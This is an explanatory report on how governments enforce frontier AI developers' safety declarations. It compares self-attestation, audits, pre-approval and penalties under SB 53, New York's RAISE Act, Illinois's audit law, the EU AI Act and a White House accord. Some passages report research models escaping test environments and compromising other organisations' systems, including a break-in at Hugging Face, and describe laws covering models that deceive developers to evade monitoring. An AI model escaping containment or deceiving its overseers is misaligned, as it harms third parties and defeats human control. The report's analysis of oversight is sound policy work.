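# Self-attestation, audits and penalties as ways to enforce AI developers' safety declarations

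## What a safety declaration is, and three ways to check one

A safety declaration is a company's formal statement that its product, or the way it makes the product, meets a stated safety standard. American carmakers have signed such statements for decades. AI developers now sign them too, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several US state laws set the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A frontier developer's declaration is usually based on its own safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

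Suppose a developer releases a new model and signs this declaration: "Our safeguards stop this model from giving material help with a biological weapon, and we followed our published safety framework."

The words about safeguards are a claim about what the model will do when somebody tries to misuse it. The claim covers every user and every trick, including tricks nobody has thought of yet, so one person who gets real help with misuse refutes it, while failed attempts only make it more plausible. The words about the framework are a claim about what people at the company did before release, namely whether they ran the tests the framework calls for on the version they shipped, and acted on the results. Experimenting with the finished model reveals almost nothing about that. The evidence is in test logs, emails and the memories of staff.

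Either claim can be true while the other is false. A company can fully follow a weak framework and still ship a dangerous model, while one that skips half its tests may happen to ship a safe model. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate a compliance review, which asks whether a company keeps to its framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes a similar division. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, has one clause against materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and another against false statements about compliance with the framework. Neither clause applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption matters more for the claim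 about the model, because an honest developer is far more likely to be wrong about a model than about whether it ran a test.

Even the claim about conduct can be false without anyone lying. Homewood and colleagues point out that boards, senior managers and employees on other projects often cannot see whether the people who run the framework follow it. The executive who signs may only be passing on what a team reported.

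### Why a government might take a company's word

A government could test the model itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why California did not start there. Frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. AI also changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. If companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, the state can use what it learns in later rules, and public bodies can verify the claims in the meantime. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, similarly argues in its discussion of the voluntary safety pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete.

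Another consideration is what legislatures will pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law.

The speed of AI development is a reason both for and against relying on declarations, though. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quotes David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, as saying that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". A review that takes several months could last longer than the model is in use, which is a reason to accept a declaration. But a false declaration will also have served its purpose before anyone checks it. Robinson himself wanted binding law.

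These reasons show that testing everything first would be slow and difficult, but they are not grounds for believing the declaration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company's own statements draw on inside access but suffer from a conflict of interest, while outside assessors, who may have no such conflict, often lack the access to judge the risk.

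### Attestation, audit and pre-approval

Under attestation, a firm may proceed once it has signed its own declaration, and any checking happens later. In an audit, someone outside the firm uses information the public cannot see to examine whether a declaration is true. Under pre-approval, a firm may not release a product until an authority, or a body acting for it, approves it.

| | Who checks | When | Who bears the cost of delay |
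|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation (a tax return) | The firm or person who signs; the state looks at some cases | Afterwards, if at all | Nobody waits, so the public carries the risk of an undiscovered error |
| Audit (a company's accounts) | An outside examiner with access to private records | On a schedule or after some event | Usually nobody, though the firm pays in fees and staff time |
| Pre-approval (a new medicine) | An authority or its delegate | Before release | The firm, which cannot sell, and the people who would have used the product |

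Tax returns are a large-scale form of self-attestation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025. It accepts most returns as filed, and it closed 497,621 audits that year, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. That is fewer than two audits for every thousand filings. But the audit rate understates how much the IRS checks. Employers and other payers also report what they paid, and IRS computers match those reports against the returns. This matching accounted for another 987,460 closed cases.

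Matching a declaration against somebody else's record seems to matter a good deal. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* compares two kinds of income. Taxpayers report wages, which their employers also report and withhold tax from, with 99 per cent accuracy. For income that nobody else reports, or hardly anybody, such as some farm, rental and sole-trader income, the net misreporting rate is about 55 per cent. The second report cannot explain the whole gap, because different people earn the two kinds of income and withholding also improves compliance. Still, the IRS repeatedly finds that taxpayers, who sign their returns either way, report income more accurately when somebody else reports it too.

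*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Its main complaint is that nobody files a second report of the facts about an AI model to compare with the developer's.

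An outside accounting firm audits a company's accounts by examining the records behind them, while the company goes on trading. The firm's opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what many people think an audit rules out, such as fraud, and the narrower job that auditors actually do. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress established in 2002, inspects and disciplines audit firms.

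For AI, the same paper proposes that auditors see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. It also notes that a developer may change a model, or the software around it, within days of the audit, so the auditor's conclusion may no longer hold. Accountants rarely face this difficulty because last year's accounts don't change.

New medicines are a familiar example of pre-approval. In the United States, a company may not sell one until the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, has approved it. The regulator mostly judges trials that the company itself paid for and wrote up, so pre-approval still relies on declarations. However, officials examine them before the public takes the drug, and can demand more evidence while the company is still waiting to sell.

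An outside test before release amounts to pre-approval only if the tester can block the release. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a Transformer article about an OpenAI model, argues that government testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company does not have to listen to them. The nearest thing to pre-approval in AI so far came in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of a class of Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. ARI called this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

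Real regimes mix these elements. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required third-party audits before release. The developer would have borne the delay, much as a drug company does. For reviews that companies commission voluntarily, Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from delaying nothing when the reviewer finds a breach to holding back certain actions until the company complies in every area.

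### Failures that leave no trace

A later check is a serious threat only if it can find the problem, and that depends heavily on the kind of problem. Cars are an easy case. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before sale, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Instead, the agency's compliance office selects new vehicles each year, buys them from ordinary dealers and has contract laboratories test them, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*.

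A faulty brake that laboratory tests miss still comes to light when people drive the car. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 questionnaires about possible defects from vehicle owners in the four quarters to March 2026, and 1,008 recalls in the same period. These figures cover all kinds of defects and don't show how many recalls began with a driver's report, but they give an idea of how many drivers help look for defects.

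A hard-to-observe failure is a breach that ordinary use, customers or regulators would not reveal, at least until serious harm occurs. Both parts of the biological-weapon declaration can fail in this way. If the safeguards are weak, the failure is likely to go unnoticed because almost no users ask about pathogens, and anyone who does get help has strong reason to keep quiet. The first public sign might be an outbreak, which investigators would struggle to trace to one model. If the safeguards are fine but the team skipped a required test, or ran it on an earlier version, the published summary and the model's behaviour would look the same as if the test had been done properly, so using the model would not reveal the breach.

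Secrecy, though sometimes justified, makes declarations even harder to check. Developers already withhold details of the chemical and biological threats they test for, in case those details help attackers, and Brundage and colleagues expect some dangerous systems to run only inside the companies that built them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz judged the most important findings about frontier AI to be the hardest to verify. His example was a set of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He wrote that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

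He slightly overstates the point about discovery. In one intrusion that summer, a system running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The victim could therefore see the harm, but tracing it to a particular developer's test was harder, and OpenAI itself took days to do so.

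### Penalties, exclusion and the question

A penalty is a punishment that an authority imposes on a firm for a breach, most often a fine. Exclusion, also called debarment, bars the firm from a market, a programme or government contracts because of a breach. Exclusion can hurt a large company far more than a fine, because the company loses the revenue from whatever it is barred from. During the passage of SB 53, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a second analysis for the California Assembly. The law counts a developer as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. Penalties can also come from laws that aren't about AI. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission,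 the US consumer protection agency, could punish developers that break their public safety promises.

Neither sanction takes effect unless someone finds out that the declaration was false. The detection probability is the chance that a check takes place times the chance that the check finds the breach. If a breach is hard to observe, each check may have only a small chance of finding it, however often checks take place.

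The threat of a later check makes a declaration reliable only if it deters developers from signing statements they know are false. It must also give developers that don't know whether their statements are true a reason to find out before signing.

No single kind of evidence can answer that question. Economic theory yields exact conditions, but only for firms that weigh costs as the theorist assumes. Randomised experiments can establish that checking changes behaviour, but in settings very different from an AI laboratory. Some industries have switched regimes, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though usually much else changed at the same time. Enforcement records list only the breaches that somebody caught, so they miss failures that are hard to observe, which is a particular problem here. Case histories can help explain how a false certificate survived, but they can't be used to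 estimate how many certificates were true.

The most direct evidence is how AI developers have behaved under their own declarations, but this record is the shortest, and much of it comes from the developers themselves. Technical tests, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it, come closest to measuring the chance that a check finds a breach, at least for the flaws researchers think to plant. Experts have also compared the regimes directly, but their judgements are only as good as the evidence they had. To trust attestation for a claim like the one about biological weapons, a government would need both experiments showing that firms respond to the threat of a check and technical tests showing that the check could find a breach.

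## The rules that AI developers face now

As of early December 2026, binding rules on frontier developers' safety declarations apply in California, under SB 53, and in the European Union, under its AI Act. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, and these start to apply in January 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent. The federal government relies on an executive order from June 2026, which invites companies to submit models for testing before release, and on the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

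| Regime | Kind | What the developer declares | Who checks | Cost of a false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Attestation | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attestation | The same, plus a register of owners and contacts | A new state office receives the filings; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
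| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Attestation, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The same as New York | An auditor that the developer hires | The same as New York |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Audit, if the developer wants one | Nothing new | Registered auditors | Nothing new for the developer; an auditor can lose its registration |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Attestation to a regulator that can run its own audit | Technical documents and, under a voluntary code, a framework and model reports | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
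| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary audit | A commitment to four layers of control | An auditor that the developer hires | None |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary testing before release | Nothing; the developer provides the model | Federal agencies | None |

None of these regimes is pre-approval. The June order has the right timing for it but gives the testers no veto.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

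Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model).

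The company chooses what the framework contains. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, for example, but the law does not require it to use any. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Each new model needs a second declaration, called a transparency report. A large developer's report includes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may publish the report on the day it releases the model, so the public can start using the model before anybody has read the report. For a model it uses only internally, the company doesn't need to publish a report but sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version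 of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. Legislators changed that to confidential summaries.

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. The ban clearly covers the biological-weapon declaration in the previous section, but it would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, or a claim about information that people can already find elsewhere in much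 the same form.

The exemption for honest mistakes covers only statements that were both sincere and reasonable. It would not protect a company whose executive believed that the safeguards worked but had almost no test results to go on. Companies therefore have some reason to check whether a statement is true before publishing it.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so if a company repeated one false sentence in its reports on five models, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or five.

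SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and lied about its catastrophic risks would break the law without facing a fine under it.

No agency has the job of checking whether the declarations are true. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but skipping a safety test does not count as one, and most of the events that do count involve harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main event that counts before any harm has occurred is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows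 a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An employee might still reveal a violation. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier draft, according to the same legislative analysis.

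### New York: the same duties and a register

The governor of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's legislators had cut fines by the same proportion.

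Most of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the ban on false statements, the good-faith exemption and the gap for smaller developers. But New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. However, the New York act has no whistleblower section of its own, so it lacks one of the few ways a false declaration might come to light.

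New York also creates an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. The office receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it can write rules that require further reporting. The act doesn't explicitly give the office power to inspect developers or test models.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about safety. A company that files false information in it, or files nothing, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

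### Illinois: an outside auditor every year

Illinois is the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, and its law follows the same template as theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike those laws, it requires an independent audit. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

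Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file, much like New York's but renewed yearly. The rules on frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives as the date when the law goes into effect.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor each year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not have to approve the choice. Even with the rule on fees, an auditor that hopes to be hired again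 the next year has a reason to please the developer.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model, both of which Brundage and colleagues consider part of a proper audit. The act's phrase "including, but not limited to" allows an auditor to ask for more records, but the auditor might have to argue for permission to run its own experiments.

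The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers framework duties, transparency reports and the ban on false statements. The act does not define the phrase. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and make recommendations, so a company could depart from its framework in some respects and still get a favourable conclusion.

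For the biological-weapon declaration, the audit clearly covers the claim that the company followed its framework. An auditor could compare the framework with the test logs and the dates. It is less clear whether the audit covers the claim that the safeguards work. A false statement about catastrophic risk would breach the section under audit, so in principle the auditor should consider whether the claim is true. But an auditor could also decide that its job is only to check procedures, and stop after confirming that the company ran some tests and recorded the results. The act doesn't settle which reading is right, and only the first would give the auditor a chance of finding weak safeguards. Neither reading requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

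Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The act also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

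An unfavourable report does not stop the company from releasing or selling anything, but it matters because of what the Attorney General might do with it. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review, before the first audit, the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Under the version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed and the House left unamended, a large developer that makes a false statement, does not follow its framework or fails to have an audit done can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

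A yearly audit may also come after the model it covers is obsolete. It could still reveal a skipped test in time to fine the developer, but too late to protect the people who used the model.

### California's registered auditors

California has since begun to regulate auditors, without making developers hire them. On 9 September 2026 the governor approved two bills on the subject.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them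 from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final version does not include this ban.

SB 813 creates a more selective credential for auditors it calls independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must set the requirements for the credential, including technical expertise and independence from the companies being assessed, and decide how it can suspend or withdraw the credential. As in Illinois, a company may pay its assessor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly creates no duty to hire one of these organisations, or to be audited at all, in order to develop or release a model.

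Developers have only a modest incentive to buy an audit. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That could help a careful company defend itself. Companies that suspect an auditor would find problems have much less reason to buy one, though their declarations most need checking.

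### The European Union: a regulator that can look for itself

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and sets obligations on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* notes. The law calls these general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure.

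In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out in more detail how companies can comply with the act. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework and, by the time each covered model goes on the European market, to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so this is still attestation, but the declaration goes to a regulator with technical staff. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

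Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. The American state laws give no agency an equivalent power. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

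Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. The Commission can fine a company that, deliberately or through negligence, breaches the act's duties, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The clause on misleading information does not cover press releases or blog posts. To fine a company over a false claim about safeguards made outside a formal request, the Commission would have to show that the claim reflected a breach of one of the underlying duties, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk.

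### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

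1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

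The accord's third layer resembles the Illinois audit, but its auditor reports to the company's own board, while the Illinois auditor's report becomes public in redacted form. None of the accord's four layers requires the findings to be published. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also has no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

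Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally binding. It creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review explains. It includes a passage on possible later legislation, quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

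The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

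State law might give some of these promises more force than the accord does. If a large developer includes the external audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then doesn't carry out the audit, California can fine it for breaking its own framework. The part of SB 53 that enforces frameworks doesn't cover the accord's promises unless a company writes them into its framework.

### Government testing before release

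In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under this framework. Developers can decline the testing, or take part and still release their models whatever the testers find.

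OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed up before the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

The order's scope depends on a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, sets the capability level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The White House has also shared the testing framework only with companies that might use it, Forlini (2026) reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In September, a coalition asked the administration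 to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it when writing legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Secrecy can be reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help people evade it. But secrecy limits what the testing can add to a developer's declaration. If a company announces that the government has tested its model, outsiders can't tell what the tests covered or how demanding they were.

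In practice the government has more influence than the order suggests. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same month showed that officials could hold back a release without a licensing law. Companies that expect such restrictions may treat a voluntary request almost as an instruction, although they have no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

### Exclusion

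Under all three state laws, the sanction for a false safety declaration is a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek in court. None of the laws bars the developer from the market for it. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but neither law makes a false safety declaration a ground for refusing or cancelling that statement. From 2029, California will be able to exclude a dishonest auditor, but it will have no such power under these laws over the developer that hired the auditor.

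The EU has a stronger tool in Article 93 of the AI Act, under which the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer that doesn't comply. These measures apply to a model, not the whole company, but the difference may be small for a firm whose revenue depends on one or two models.

The US government has already shut an AI developer out of part of a market, though not for a false declaration. Shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware. The label came out of a dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. The case was still unresolved when Trump signed the June order.

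## Theory: when the threat of a check makes a declaration true

Whether a $1 million fine deters a company from making a false declaration depends on how much the company would gain from the falsehood and how likely somebody is to discover it. The economist Gary Becker worked out the general relationship in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

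A company that cares only about money faces a simple version of this choice. Call its gain from a false declaration g, the sanction F and the detection probability p. The company gets the gain either way but pays the sanction only if somebody discovers the breach, so a false declaration costs it p × F on average. It declares truthfully when

g < p × F.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) applies the same condition to harmful acts in general. Because p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the breach, p is 10 per cent a year if an audit takes place every year and would find one breach in ten, or if it takes place every second year, on average, and would find one in five.

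Suppose a developer could gain $20 million by skipping its remaining biological-weapon tests and releasing a model a month early. (I invented this figure to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real gain could be much larger.) If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the company comes out $19 million ahead even if it is certain to be fined. If exclusion would cost it $500 million in lost business, it does better by telling the truth as long as p, the chance of being caught and excluded, exceeds 4 per cent. If a yearly audit finds one breach in ten, the sanction must exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable.

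Fines could add up to such sums if a court counted many violations. The table shows how many violations, each fined at the maximum, it would take to outweigh a $20 million gain. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it rises to $3 million after the first violation.

| Chance of detection | Sanction must exceed | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York |
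|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | 21 | 8 |
| 50% | $40 million | 41 | 15 |
| 10% | $200 million | 201 | 68 |
| 4% | $500 million | 501 | 168 |
| 1% | $2 billion | 2,001 | 668 |

If a company repeated a false sentence in five model reports, five violations would not be enough to deter it in any row of the table. But a court that treated each day of publication as a new violation would count more than 200 in less than seven months. The method of counting could matter more than the size of each fine, and when the company signs, it can't be sure which method a court would use. Counting matters less in the EU, where fines for a company with a turnover of €10 billion are capped at €300 million. The expected value of a fine at that cap would exceed a €20 million gain if p were above about 7 per cent.

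Sometimes a company that gets caught also loses its gain from the breach. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a model of AI systems whose proposals an auditor may check, assumes that a proposer who gets caught both loses the benefit and pays a penalty. For the $20 million release, losing the gain makes little difference if p is 10 per cent, because the penalty must still exceed $180 million. It makes much more difference if an effective audit takes place before release. If the audit caught 96 per cent of breaches and the company then couldn't release the model, a $1 million fine would be enough, because the company would almost never collect the $20 million.

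In the basic condition only the product of p and F matters, so a government could save money by auditing rarely and punishing harshly. Becker reached this conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing $200 million deters a company that dislikes risk more than a 50 per cent chance of losing $40 million, even though the average loss is the same. Frequent audits with smaller fines would be the stronger deterrent for a company that likes risk.

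Punishing every breach harshly can encourage worse ones, though. Polinsky and Shavell explain that offenders who are going to break some rule need a reason to choose the less harmful breach. If a developer faced exclusion for filing a report late, it would have little reason not to hide its test results too.

### How likely an audit is to find the breach

A company that intends to deceive can choose what to lie about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system of checks is only about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest check, because a violator has to get past only one. Suppose an audit would find a skipped test 60 per cent of the time but weak safeguards only 5 per cent of the time. A company that could save the same amount either way would cut spending on safeguards, so the relevant p would be 5 per cent.

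Repeating the audit raises the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits have about a 69 per cent chance.

That calculation treats each audit as an independent chance to find the fault, which is optimistic if the auditor doesn't know how to recognise it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models AI systems that audit other AI systems. In its model, adding auditors that share the same underlying technology eventually stops helping, because they all miss the same faults. I expect human auditors who rely on the same set of tests to have a similar problem.

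False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honesty protects companies less if honest ones are sometimes punished too. Polinsky and Shavell show that a sanction's deterrent effect is proportional to the chance of catching a guilty party minus the chance of wrongly punishing an innocent one. If an audit finds one breach in ten, the sanction needed to outweigh a $20 million gain is $200 million. If the audit also wrongly accuses one honest company in twenty, the sanction needed doubles to $400 million.

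A finding also has to lead to a penalty. If the authorities win only half of the cases they bring, the sanction must double again to deter as much.

### What a clean audit proves

The public's problem, unlike the company's, is to work out whether a declaration is true when the developer has passed an audit.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 declarations are false, and an audit catches 30 per cent of the false ones and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the true ones. It then clears 70 false declarations and 855 true ones. About 7.6 per cent of the cleared declarations are false, compared with 10 per cent before the audit, so a clean result gives the public very little information. If the audit catches 90 per cent of the false declarations, with the same false-alarm rate, it clears only 10 of them, and the chance that a cleared declaration is false falls to about 1.2 per cent.

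The weaker audit raises 75 alarms, and 45 of them are about companies that told the truth. A government that excluded every company with an alarm would mostly punish honest ones, so it would need a second, closer investigation before imposing a severe sanction.

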